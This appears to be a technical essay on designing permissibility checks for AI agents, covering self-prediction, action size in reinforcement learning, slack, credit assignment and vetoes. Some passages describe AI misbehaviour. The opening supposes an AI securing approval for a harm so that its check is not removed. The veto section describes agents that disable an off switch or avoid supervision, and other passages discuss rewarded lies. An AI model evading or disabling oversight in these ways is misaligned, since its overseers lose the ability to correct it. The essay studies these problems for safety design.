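A check that works at every step also removes the worst implication of actualism. The murderer who would otherwise kill ten people tomorrow can't justify killing one today, because tomorrow's check will forbid the ten killings. But he can still justify it under actualism if he expects no check tomorrow. The most dangerous case for an actualist check seems to be an AI that predicts it will do great harm once its engineers remove the check. It could get a smaller harm approved now, perhaps even one that prevents the removal.

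### Predictions that nobody tests

The assistant's estimate of p may also be wrong, and an estimate that is too low is much harder to correct than one that is too high. If the estimate is too high, the assistant accepts jobs, misses deadlines and learns from the failures. If it is too low, the assistant declines the jobs and gets no evidence of its mistake, while its record looks good because it never misses a deadline.

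Suppose the assistant estimates p as (jobs finished + 1) / (jobs accepted + 2), a standard formula that starts at one half and moves toward the observed rate. It accepts the first job because the estimate is exactly at the threshold. If it fails that job, the estimate drops to one third. By that estimate, accepting is worth only about 1.67, so the assistant declines every later job. It also stops accepting jobs permanently if its failures outnumber its successes at any later point. An assistant that actually finishes 90 percent of its jobs has a one in nine chance of getting stuck this way. It then keeps choosing an option worth 2 when accepting would be worth 2.8.

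This is more likely when the check is new. An assistant that had long missed deadlines before the check was added will predict that it will miss more. That prediction may now be false, but the assistant will never find out if it declines every task.

One remedy is to include the value of what the assistant would learn. Suppose it thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it would always finish such jobs and a 70 percent chance that it never would. Accepting one job has an expected value of 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6, which is 0.4 less than declining. But if the assistant finishes, it can gain 1 on every later job by accepting, so the expected gain from n later jobs is 0.3n. With two or more later jobs, this gain exceeds the 0.4 lost by accepting the first. A check will still reject the first job unless it evaluates that job together with the later ones. The client whose contract serves as the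 trial may reasonably object, which is a reason to start with jobs where failure would do little harm.

### Deliberating and predicting at the same time

Some philosophers think it is incoherent to predict a choice while making it. Suppose someone lying in bed thinks she will probably stay there, and takes this as a reason to get up. If the reason persuades her, she will get up, and her prediction will no longer be true. *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* (White, 2020) uses this example to explain a thesis of Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, which Levi summed up as "deliberation crowds out prediction".

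In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz calls the two versions of the thesis weak and strong. On the weak version, a person choosing among options doesn't give any of them a probability of 0 or 1, and on the strong version, she doesn't give them probabilities at all.

Spohn's argument for the strong thesis starts from the idea that the odds at which a person will bet on rain show how probable she thinks it is. Suppose she can also bet on her own act, which is worth 1 less to her than the alternative. One bet costs 1 and pays 3, and another costs 98 and pays 100. If these were bets on rain, she would have to think rain at least one-third likely to take the first and at least 98% likely to take the second. But when the bets are on her own act, either one gains her 2 if she does it, which is more than the 1 she loses by doing it. She should be equally happy to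 take either bet and then do the act, so her willingness to bet doesn't show how probable she thinks the act is.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, adds that someone who prefers one option would pay any price up to the full prize for a bet that she will choose it. If her betting odds express her probabilities, she is certain that she will choose that option. The other options then aren't serious possibilities for her, so a theory of rational choice has no options left to rule out. Levi claims that such probabilities don't help a deliberating agent decide, not that she contradicts herself by having them.

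In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects the thesis. A rational agent may doubt that she will choose rationally, and even if she is certain she will, she may not yet have worked out which option is rational. Being certain you won't drink petrol with dinner doesn't make you unable to drink it. Hájek also argues that the ban would extend beyond the agent's own choices. If he is choosing between Italy and Iraq for a holiday, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, he couldn't have a probability for her worrying either. *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002) objects that Levi's arguments rely on a flawed model of how to measure belief.

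Hájek's objections are strong against a complete ban on forecasting one's own choice, but they don't defeat Levi's more modest claim. A forecast of the choice an AI is now making shouldn't count for or against any of its options. Rabinowicz suggests a version of the thesis that suits a machine, in which one part of the mind may hold the forecast as long as the part that chooses doesn't use it.

The dispute doesn't affect the actualist's calculation, because Levi himself allows agents to predict their later choices. While deciding whether to agree, the professor may predict that she won't write the review. Once she has agreed, she has to drop that prediction, because she is now deciding whether to write it. An engineer could easily build a check that keeps the earlier forecast and removes "write the review" from her options because she won't do it. That check would approve her failure to write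 the review.

Jennie Louise (2009), whom Hájek quotes, describes the worry that an agent who predicts its later conduct, rather than deliberating about it, treats itself as an object pushed around by forces outside its control and not as an agent who can act for reasons. She answers that agency comes in degrees. Hájek sees no conflict, since onlookers predict what people will do without denying that they are agents.

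White imagines a friend who has come into money and says he will probably gamble it away. The friend agrees that saving it would be better but insists that he is only making a prediction. He is speculating about his own conduct when it is his to decide. But White also thinks that someone who always says cruel things to her mother on the phone may be right not to call her on Mother's Day, even though she could call and be kind. He separates these cases by proposing that agents may not use predictions of their own failings to pursue interests that a better person would have to set aside. Under this limit, the professor may decline for the student's sake, but she may not use her laziness as an excuse for a free week.

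White's limit gives a reason not to let predicted lapses excuse a forbidden act. But the limit is hard to program because the professor answers "no" in both cases, and the check would have to identify the reason behind each answer.

An agent can also change the forecast by making a decision. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) points out that a decision, like a prediction, gives you a view of your future, but one based on your reasons for acting rather than on evidence of what is likely. If the assistant decides today to proofread the contract on Wednesday, it can base its forecast on that decision instead of its record, but only if its decisions reliably lead to action. Otherwise it has to rely on the record.

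### The five-and-ten problem

A program can go badly wrong when it reasons about the act it is about to choose. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives a formal example in which a program can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and its only goal is to get as much money as possible. The program has access to its own code and the code of its surroundings, which simply pay out whichever bill it takes.

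The program searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. Given enough time to search, it takes the 5, even though no true account of the payouts seems to favor that choice.

The proof is about the sentence "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0", which we call P.

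1. Suppose a proof of P exists. The program will eventually find a proof that favors the 5, and take the 5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the program takes the 5 and gets 5.
3. The second half is also true. In standard logic, an "if" sentence with a false first part is true whatever its second part says, and it is false that the program takes the 10.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The program can carry out this reasoning itself, because it knows its own code.
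5. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, states that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P.
6. So the program can prove P, and it takes the 5.

The sentence about the 10 is true only because the program doesn't take the 10. More computation won't help, because the program has made no logical error.

Probabilities lead to a similar difficulty. The usual formula for the probability of an outcome given an act divides by the probability of the act, so it gives 0/0 if the agent is certain it won't perform the act. A little uncertainty makes the answer defined but doesn't make it sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a robot that always turns left because it believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case other things would go wrong too. The robot therefore expects turning right to end terribly, although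 the path on the right may be fine.

An AI could make the same mistake about permissibility. If the assistant is certain that it always declines contracts, it may conclude that it would accept one only if it were malfunctioning. Since a malfunctioning assistant would ruin the contract, it may then judge accepting to be impermissible. If it declines for that reason, it never gets evidence against its conclusion, as with the untested prediction.

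Demski and Garrabrant consider making the agent try each act occasionally, at moments it can't predict, so that it learns the act's actual consequences. They find that this works in many cases but not all, because what an agent learns from a random act may not hold when the act is its normal behavior. For example, someone applying for a job as a security guard might profit from a single theft nobody could have predicted, but lose the job if the interviewer could see that he regularly steals.

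They argue that nobody has a satisfactory formal account of what would happen if an agent did something it won't do, and every check on unchosen options needs one. They don't expect real machines to fail to pick up the larger bill. An engineer can avoid the simplest form of the problem by having the check treat each option in turn as chosen, without estimating how likely the AI is to choose it, and by using predictions only for later steps.

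### Agents that predict themselves

Self-AIXI, a theoretical agent that Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, already works in roughly this way. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal reinforcement learner, considers every computable environment it might be in and searches through all future courses of action for the best. Self-AIXI replaces this search with self-prediction. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), it holds beliefs about which policy it is running and uses them to predict its later actions. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward, given those predictions.

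*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) compares this to how people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following. In the previous section's terms, Self-AIXI is an actualist about its later acts. It supposes its present act instead of predicting it, so it never divides by the probability of an act it won't take.

Self-AIXI learns about itself by shifting belief toward the policies that best predicted its actions. Suppose it assigns probability 0.3 to a policy that declines contracts but would finish one if it had accepted it, and 0.7 to a policy that declines contracts and would not finish. Accepting then has an expected value of 1.6, which is less than the value of declining, so it declines. Both policies predicted this equally well, so the probabilities don't change. But if it accepted, it would finish the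 work, because finishing is worth 3 and not finishing is worth 1. Self-AIXI therefore underestimates how likely it is to finish, and because it keeps declining, it never gets the evidence that would correct the estimate.

The 2023 paper argued that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI. The argument requires Self-AIXI's own policy to be among those it considers, a property game theorists call a "grain of truth". This is difficult to arrange because an agent that calculates with a whole class of policies is usually more complex than any policy in the class, so it falls outside the class.

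A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably do, including programs that consult the oracle. A program could ask the oracle whether it is more likely than not to output 1, then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random when a probability exactly equals the threshold in the question. The program then outputs 1 half the time, which is consistent with the oracle's answers. With such an oracle, an agent can belong to the class of agents it reasons about. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* both use reflective oracles to include Self-AIXI's policy among its own hypotheses.

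No computer can run a reflective oracle exactly, though a program could approach one by revising its answers forever. Even if the true policy is on the list, the agent may not come to believe it, as the contract example shows. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) notes that Self-AIXI still has to explore enough. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) reports that the original proof relied on unjustified assumptions, and repairs it by having the agent choose at random with a small probability. With this change, the agent comes close to the best possible performance in the long run.

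That remedy is awkward for an AI that may do only what is permissible, because the check may have rejected the randomly chosen act. If the engineer limits the random choices to approved acts, the assistant will never try accepting, which is the act it needs to learn about.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that Self-AIXI also keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Because it doesn't treat itself as part of its environment, Self-AIXI offers little help to an AI whose environment contains copies of that AI, or people who read the AI's code and respond to what they expect it to do.

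### How well language models predict themselves

Whether current systems can supply a usable value of p is an empirical question, and Binder and colleagues found encouraging evidence in 2024. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), they trained language models to predict their own behavior in hypothetical situations, and these models did better than other models trained to predict the same behavior. They concluded that a model has access to information about itself that outsiders lack.

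Later results are less favorable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence for such privileged access mixed. It cites a 2025 study by Song and colleagues, who asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave those sentences. A model's answers tracked its own probabilities no better than those of other models.

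*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) reports the most extensive test. They measured the behavior of nine language models from six labs on nine evaluations, running the three most capable models both with and without reasoning. The evaluations covered behaviors such as lying under pressure, breaking a company's policy while using tools, and abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. Each evaluation had many conditions. In the one on abandoning correct answers, each condition was a school or university subject, and they recorded how often the model gave way in each subject. They then asked for predictions of these rates and calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 0 means the predictions carry no information about which conditions are worse and 1 means a perfect match.

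| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, asked the same about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model, shown its own record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| A different model, shown that record | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions and asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
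| Other models' predictions about themselves, from the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

More information helped, but asking a model about itself in particular did not. The most capable models' self-reports were no more accurate than those of smaller ones, although the margin of error was too wide to rule out a small improvement. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models apply to themselves a general theory of how AI assistants behave.

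This need not contradict Binder and colleagues, because the two tests measure different things. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model may be able to report a feature of a single response because it computes that feature while producing the response. The model doesn't represent at any one moment how often it behaves in some way across many situations. An actualist check mostly needs this second kind of knowledge, because whether the assistant will proofread a contract on Wednesday depends on what else arrives in the inbox and on many small choices before then.

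For a check with a threshold, systematic bias matters more than correlation. When the models had only a description of the situation, their predicted rates averaged 0.19 below the measured ones, and most of the evaluations measured harmful behavior. If the assistant would miss 60 percent of its deadlines and understated this by 19 points, it would report 41 percent. The check would then calculate the value of accepting as 1 + 2 × 0.59 = 2.18 and approve it, when the true value is 1.8. Asking the models about AI agents in general removed much of the bias without making the predictions less accurate.

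An engineer would therefore do better to have another system estimate p from the assistant's record. But the record has to come from real work or something very close to it. When Blandfort and Pawar measured the models on invented scenarios that resembled the evaluations, the results correlated with the original behavior at only 0.14. Harmless practice jobs may therefore reveal little about how the assistant would treat a real contract.

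A check could also forecast its own later verdicts. In one task from *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), a model reads an ethical dilemma and, without solving it, predicts the probability it would give each of two actions after reasoning step by step. This is close to the prediction an actualist check needs if a slower, more careful version of the same check will run at the later step.

Training a model to predict its own behavior creates a further difficulty, because the training also changes that behavior. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. They trained four models on records of each model's own behavior. The models became better at the particular kind of prediction they had practiced, but their predictions partly described how they had behaved before the training.

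Suppose that training an assistant to expect to finish a fraction p of its jobs leads it to finish a fraction 0.2 + 0.5p. It starts out finishing 80 percent. Training it on that record lowers the rate to 60 percent, and repeating this with each new record lowers it to 50 percent and then 45 percent, which is below the threshold for accepting. Its predictions would match its behavior only at 40 percent. These figures are invented, and real training might change behavior in the other direction or hardly at all. But the engineer would still have to measure the assistant again after each round of training and after installing the check, since a check that works also changes how many jobs the assistant finishes.

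## How the size of an action in reinforcement learning changes what is approved

To calculate an action value, a designer must first decide how long one action lasts. For a robot, one action may be a motor tick, a command held for a second, or a routine such as opening a door. For a language model, it may be a token, a reply, or a task that runs for days. The environment rarely determines this length, so the designer chooses it, and the choice can change what a permissibility check approves.

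*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) sets out the standard framework for mixing actions of different sizes. In this framework, an "option" is a course of action that may last many steps. "Routine" is a clearer word here, because everything on a check's list is also an option. A routine has three parts: a policy that selects actions while the routine runs, a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state, and an initiation set of states where the agent can start it. "Open the door" would have a policy for reaching the knob, grasping it and turning it. It would stop once the door was open, and the agent could start it only where there was a door.

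A single action is a routine that always stops after one step, so the system can choose from one list that contains both muscle twitches and trips to distant cities. It can compare them because the value of each routine is the reward earned while the routine runs plus the value of the state in which it stops.

### When size makes no difference

Suppose Ruth's assistant is writing a two-sentence reply to a client, and the possible replies have these values:

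| First sentence | Second sentence | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Apologize | Give a new date | 10 |
| Apologize | Offer a discount | 7 |
| Thank the client | Offer a discount | 9 |
| Thank the client | Give a new date | 8 |

A maximizing check on whole replies approves only the first. A check on single sentences that assumes the best continuation assigns 10 to apologizing and 9 to thanking, so it approves the apology and then the new date, in agreement with the check on whole replies.

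They agree in every case of this kind. Let V\*(s) be the best total the agent can still reach from state s, and let Q\*(s, a) be the total it gets by taking action a and then continuing in the best way. The gap of an action is g = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), the amount by which the action lowers the best reachable total. It is never negative. A course of N actions starts with a best reachable total of V\*(s₁), each action lowers this by its gap, and whatever remains at the end is what the course earns:

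total value = V\*(s₁) − (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)

A maximizing check approves only actions with a gap of zero. If every action in a course passes, the course earns V\*(s₁), so no course is better. Conversely, if a course is one of the best, its gaps add up to zero, and since none is negative, each is zero and every action passes. The courses built from approved actions are therefore exactly the best courses, whatever the size of the actions. If chance affects the results, the same holds for expected totals. Sutton and colleagues similarly point out that adding routines to a list of single actions leaves V\* and Q\* unchanged, because the agent can do just as well with single actions. Gustafsson's observation that possibilist verdicts don't depend on how finely we divide the alternatives thus extends from one choice to a series.

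The argument fails for actualist values, as the professor's case showed, and it requires a list from which the agent can build the best course. Sutton and colleagues describe a grid of four rooms with eight routines, each of which takes the agent from a room to one of its hallways. If the goal is in a hallway, these routines are enough, and a planner finds an optimal plan after two rounds of calculation. If the goal is in the middle of a room, the hallway routines alone can't solve the task, but a maximizing check with only those routines on its list would still approve the best of them.

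Finally, the task has to end. Suppose Ruth asks the assistant to back up her files at some point, and the backup is worth 1 on any day. Waiting one more day always has a gap of zero, so an assistant that waits forever takes only approved steps and earns nothing. Designers can prevent this by multiplying the value of a reward by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, for each step of delay, so that waiting has a gap above zero.

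### How slack adds up

With a slack of 1, the check on whole replies approves the replies worth 10 and 9. The check on single sentences approves thanking the client, because the best total the assistant can still reach after that is 9, which is 1 below 10. It then approves the new date, which brings the total to 8, because 8 is 1 below the 9 that was still reachable. The sentence check therefore allows a reply worth 8, which the check on whole replies rejects.

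With a slack of ε per action, a course of N actions can lose up to N × ε. Suppose a reply is worth between 0 and 1 and contains 1,000 tokens. A slack of 0.01 per token allows a total loss of 10, but the reply can lose at most 1, so passing the check guarantees nothing about the reply's value. A reply worth 0 could pass if 100 of its tokens each lowered the best reachable value by 0.01. To guarantee that the reply is within 0.01 of the best, the slack per token would have to be 0.00001.

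The check would still block some bad replies. While the assistant has room to retract a lie, the best reachable value may stay high. If it does, the token that ends the message has a large gap and fails. Slow, irreversible losses are the greater danger, as when the assistant shortens a report word by word.

Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, studied slack in medicine. A system that recommends only the treatment with the best chance of survival hides others that are almost as good and may have milder side effects. They wanted the system to offer several near-equivalent treatments at each step and let the clinician or patient choose. This closely resembles Bostrom's proposal, in which permissible actions are chosen according to people's wishes.

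They prove that a slack of ε per step produces a total loss of at most ε/(1 − γ), the sum of the discounted losses ε + γε + γ²ε + …. If γ is 0.99, the total can be 100 times the slack. However, they prefer to define slack as a share of the best reachable value, since a fixed margin that does little harm to a healthy patient might be devastating for a sick one.

Losses also accumulate when each action is allowed to give up a percentage of the value. If all the reward comes at the end and each action may give up 10 percent of the best value still reachable, ten actions can leave 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, of the original value. Tang and colleagues explain that each action's value is calculated as if every later action will be the best one, but the approved set doesn't guarantee this, because somebody may choose a slightly worse action every time.

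They offer two repairs. The first assumes, for a slack of 10 percent, that the future will be worth only 90 percent of the best possible. This keeps the total loss within bounds but can be very strict. When all the reward comes at the end, an earlier action passes only if 0.9 × Q\* is at least 0.9 × V\*, which leaves no slack. A language model would then have to choose a best possible token at every step before the last.

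The second repair values each action by the worst course that the check would later allow. In the example of the two-sentence reply, thanking the client is valued at 8, because the check would then approve the new date. With a slack of 1, the check rejects thanking, so the assistant can no longer give the acceptable reply worth 9.

The second repair may also have no consistent result if the agent can return to an earlier state. In an example from Tang and colleagues, moving right from a certain state earns 1, while moving left leads away from the reward. The discount factor is 0.9 and the slack is 20 percent, so an action needs a value of at least 0.8. If the check rejects moving left, then moving left once and coming straight back to collect the reward is worth 0.81, so the check should approve it. But if the check approves moving left, the agent may go back and forth forever, which is worth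 0, so the check should reject it.

A simpler remedy is to keep a running total of the gaps and approve an action only if the total stays within the slack for the whole reply. When outcomes are certain, this approves exactly the replies that a check on whole replies would approve, which here are those worth 10 and 9. The disadvantage is that the check requires a record of what the AI has already done. An AI that could declare a task finished and start a new one would also get the full slack again each time.

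### Actions too short to compare

Dividing behavior into very short actions can make a check ineffective, even if its designer did not intend it to be lenient. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, prove that the differences between action values shrink toward zero as time steps get shorter. An action that lasts a fiftieth of a second earns little reward and barely changes the state, so the agent's prospects are almost the same whichever action it takes.

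Suppose a robot pushes a patient's wheelchair in the wrong direction and incurs a penalty of 2 for every second it continues. The table compares a fixed slack of 0.1 per command with a slack of 0.1 per second.

| Length of one command | Gap | Fixed slack of 0.1 | Slack of 0.1 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2 | rejected | rejected |
| 0.1 seconds | 0.2 | rejected | rejected |
| 0.02 seconds | 0.04 | approved | rejected |

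At 50 commands per second, the robot can push the wheelchair the wrong way indefinitely without any command failing the check with fixed slack.

A maximizing check has no slack to accumulate, but it still needs accurate values. If its estimates are off by 0.1, it can't reliably rank two commands whose true values differ by 0.04. Tallec and colleagues found that standard versions of Q-learning with neural networks collapse when the time steps are small. The earlier argument's exact result about action size is therefore of limited use to an engineer who has to estimate the values.

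They fix this by dividing the difference between action values by the length of the step. This gives a rate of loss, which does not vanish as the steps get shorter. A check could similarly define slack as a rate, c. Over T seconds, the AI would then lose at most about c × T, however many commands it issued.

This works for steering, but the proof assumes that an action changes little in a short time. Releasing a truck's brake on a hill takes a moment and may do more harm than an hour of bad steering. Its gap doesn't shrink with its duration, so slack that shrinks with duration gives it almost no leeway, which seems right. But the same rule would give almost no leeway to the command that sends an email, so the check might reject a message only slightly worse than the best one.

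Tokens don't have a natural duration in any morally useful sense. A designer could give each token a small, fixed amount of slack, but then the assistant could get more slack in total by writing a longer reply. The running total avoids this if its limit doesn't grow with the length of the reply.

### Routines that can't be interrupted

A long routine can also act as a commitment. In the contract case, an actualist check rejects accepting the job because the assistant would then attend to new messages and miss the deadline. Suppose the engineer adds a routine called "accept and proofread" that keeps control until the work is finished. The assistant then never turns to its inbox, so the routine is worth 3. Declining is worth only 2, so even an actualist check approves the routine. It would also approve "accept and review" for the professor if that were a single action for her. Her character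 would be no better, but she would no longer have a later choice to get wrong.

Listing "accept and proofread" as one item commits the assistant to proofreading only if the routine keeps control, so that the assistant can't abandon it partway. When it does, the routine lets the assistant secure, in Portmore's terms, a course of action that it couldn't secure before.

But if nothing can interrupt the routine, the assistant can't respond to new information. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the hospital will urgently need Ruth's medical records while the assistant is proofreading, and that ignoring the request would reduce the routine's value by 20. The routine is then worth 3 − 0.1 × 20 = 1, and the check rejects it.

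An agent can check at each step whether stopping its routine and choosing again has a higher value than continuing, and switch if it does. Sutton and colleagues prove that if the values are correct, this never makes the agent worse off on average, and makes it better off if it has any chance of reaching a state where switching has a higher value.

They illustrate the theorem with an agent that crosses a plane using seven routines, each of which leads straight to a landmark. The best route takes 600 steps if the agent must complete every routine. If it can interrupt them, it cuts the corners and takes 474 steps. The best route using single movements takes 425 steps but requires far more computation to find. In another example, moving a mass from one resting position to another takes over 200 steps if it must come to rest halfway, and 121 if the agent can switch routines before then. Wan, Naik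 and Sutton (2021), in *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options*, extended interruption to problems in which the agent maximizes its average reward per step.

If the assistant can interrupt its proofreading to send the medical records, it misses the deadline but avoids the larger harm, which gives a value of 1. The routine then has an expected value of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, so the check approves it.

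The theorem only supports interruptions that increase value, and abandoning the job for ordinary mail would reduce it. Allowing interruptions therefore need not bring back the original problem, which was that the assistant would stop. An engineer can keep most of the benefit of a commitment by letting the check's values, not the assistant's habits, decide when a routine ends early. People also need to be able to stop the routine, in case those values are wrong.

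The theorem assumes that a single scale of value applies throughout, but Quinn's self-torturer doesn't have one. Quinn thinks the self-torturer needs a commitment that he keeps even when the comparison used in the rule favors abandoning it.

### Moral scores for tokens, turns and replies

A designer can also train a language model with a moral score as the reward, and the size of an action then affects which outputs the score encourages. *SeeUPO* (2026) explains that in token-level training, each token is an action and the state is the text so far. In sequence-level training, the action is a complete reply, so answering a single question involves one choice, while a conversation or a task with tools involves one per turn.

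Designers usually reward whole replies, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), but training still has to adjust the probabilities of tokens. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the basic formula, which multiplies (R − b), the reply's reward minus a baseline, by the direction of change that would make the reply more likely. The logarithm of a reply's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, so the same multiplier applies to every token. If the reply scores below the baseline, training pushes to lower the probability of every token in it.

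Suppose the assistant writes a 500-token reply that contains a 10-token lie, and the moral score is 1 below the baseline. Training discourages the other 490 tokens as strongly as the lie. Over many replies, this partly averages out, because the harmless tokens also appear in replies with good scores. But the longer the output, the harder it is to tell from the score which part was wrong. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for assigning credit, reports that replies to reasoning problems range from about 500 tokens to more than 30,000, while agents' tasks can run for over 100 turns. GRPO, a method that compares several replies to the same prompt, gives every token in a reply the same credit. In a long task, it therefore penalizes a wrong tool call at turn 3 and the dozens of correct actions after it equally.

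Methods also differ in how they reuse replies from a slightly older version of the model, which they weight by how much more or less likely the current model is to produce them. GRPO computes a separate weight for each token, while *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) uses one weight for the whole reply, because the reward also applies to the whole reply. Suppose one token in a 100-token reply has become twice as likely and the others haven't changed. Under GRPO, that token has a weight of 2 and the rest have a weight of 1. Under the newer method, every token has a weight of about 1.007. *HISPO* (2026) objects that this treats an entire chain of reasoning as one unit. For a moral score, a single weight suits a judgment about the whole reply but doesn't single out a lie within it.

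Other recent methods divide the credit more finely. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) first sets the credit for each action in a long task, then spreads it over the action's tokens. In an example from *VETTA* (2026), a simulated household agent finds a book and looks at it under a desk lamp. The turn in which it picks up the book receives a credit of 2.348. The word "from" in that turn is adjusted by −0.695, which still leaves it with 1.653. If a moral score worked this way, training could encourage a questionable phrase because the turn as a whole was good.

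A moral score will often be one reward among several. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) points out that when every token receives the summed credit from all the rewards, most of that credit comes from rewards unrelated to the token, and the unrelated share grows with the number of rewards. Suppose a reply earns +2 for keeping a client and −1 for lying. Every token receives +1, so training makes the lie more likely. In tests on three tasks with six models, assigning each reward to its relevant tokens produced the best average performance. This method would help in the example if the lie had nothing to do with keeping the client. But if the lie persuaded the client to stay, its tokens should receive both rewards, which still sum to +1. A large enough reward can therefore outweigh the penalty for wrongdoing, whereas a permissibility check is supposed to exclude wrongdoing.

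Zhang proves that a log of text, actions and rewards is sometimes not enough to work out the right credit for an action, or even whether it helped or did harm. Suppose half of Ruth's clients are privately angry. The assistant can tell which ones, though the log doesn't record it, and offers discounts to exactly those clients. Every client stays. If the angry clients would have left without a discount, discounts help. If they would have stayed anyway, and the calm ones would have found a discount suspicious and left, discounts do harm on average. The log is the same in both cases. To find out which is true, an engineer would need to restore the same situation and try the other action, or have good grounds for treating different clients as comparable.

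Scoring only completed tasks creates a different problem, because an agent that expects a bad score may avoid finishing. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) adds a reward at the end of a task that depends on how well others can expect to do afterward. It proves that the best policy will finish if the agent can always reach an end, every step carries a penalty, and there is no discounting. Suppose finishing brings a score of −5 and each further step subtracts 0.01. Without discounting, the penalties for endless delay grow without limit, so the agent finishes. With a discount factor of 0.99, they total only 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, so the agent does better by never finishing.

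### Learning under vetoes

A check that runs during training may replace an action the AI has chosen. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied how different learning methods respond to such overrides:

- Q-learning learns the policy that would be best if no overrides existed. So does a version of Sarsa that values the next step by the action the agent would have chosen.
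- A version of Sarsa that uses the action actually carried out allows for later overrides but ignores the current one. It may therefore avoid situations in which it expects supervision.
- Methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward take all overrides into account. They may learn to satisfy the supervisor only where this earns more reward.

Experiments in small simulated worlds matched these predictions. Q-learning left its off switch alone but drank whisky that made its later actions unreliable. The direct search avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. The methods behaved differently because the direct search takes account of changes to its own actions and Q-learning does not. Langlois and Everitt note that a designer can get good behavior from Q-learning in both cases by choosing which action to record. When the agent is drunk, the designer records the action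 it chose, so that Q-learning treats drunkenness as a fact about the world. When a supervisor steps in, the designer records the action carried out. So the designer has to decide what counts as the agent's action, as well as how long an action lasts.

An AI that ignores vetoes has no incentive to evade them, but it doesn't learn to avoid the vetoed act either. It keeps proposing the act and may carry it out once somebody removes the check. Langlois and Everitt say this is arguably preferable to misbehavior that is better hidden, because the supervisor can see that the reward is faulty.

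Their guarantee for Q-learning also requires the agent to keep carrying out every action in every state, which a permanent veto prevents. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports a similar limit for language models trained on outcomes. When a model rarely switched away from a familiar action before this training, it did not learn that switching led to higher reward, and it switched even less afterward. If a check vetoes an act whenever the AI proposes it, training provides no evidence about what the act would have done. A designer could penalize the AI for each veto, but the AI would then learn which acts the check rejects, and these may not be the acts that are wrong.

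Langlois and Everitt did not test the methods now commonly used to train language models. Those methods make high-scoring replies more likely, so they seem closer to the direct search than to Q-learning. A designer therefore shouldn't assume that these methods will ignore vetoes.

The size of what a check vetoes can change which replies an assistant usually sends, even when the set of approved replies stays the same. Suppose a check allows only honest replies to the client. Without the check, 90 percent of the assistant's replies would begin "The translation is late because". Of those, 99 percent would blame a computer failure and 1 percent would admit that Ruth forgot. The other 10 percent would begin with an apology and be honest. If the check rejects whole replies and the assistant tries again until one passes, about 92 percent of the replies it sends will begin with the apology. If the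 check instead blocks only the token that would start the lie, and the assistant picks another token in proportion to its original probabilities, 90 percent will still begin "The translation is late because" and then admit that Ruth forgot.

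## Checking whole policies

A check on policies gives one verdict covering what the AI would do in every situation it may meet. *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021) describes a system that works this way. The AI follows whichever policy does its task best among those that satisfy a moral principle.

They were dissatisfied with two simpler methods. The first adds moral penalties to the AI's reward. This puts the task and the ethics on a single scale, and a small change in a penalty can then produce a large change in behavior. The second uses an "ethical governor", a module that allows or forbids each action as it comes up, but it checks only the AI's next step.

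### The best policy that passes

Let Π be the set of policies the AI could follow, V^π the value of policy π for the task, and ρ(π) the moral principle, which is either true or false of a policy. The AI's problem is then:

maximize V^π over all π in Π, subject to ρ(π) being true

This has the same structure as Bostrom's permissibility model, with policies in place of actions and the task in place of humanity's extrapolated wishes. Svegliato and colleagues call a system "unrealizable" if no policy satisfies the principle, and they advise the developer to rethink it. They define the "price of morality" as the most the AI can lose, from any starting state, by following the best accepted policy instead of the best policy overall.

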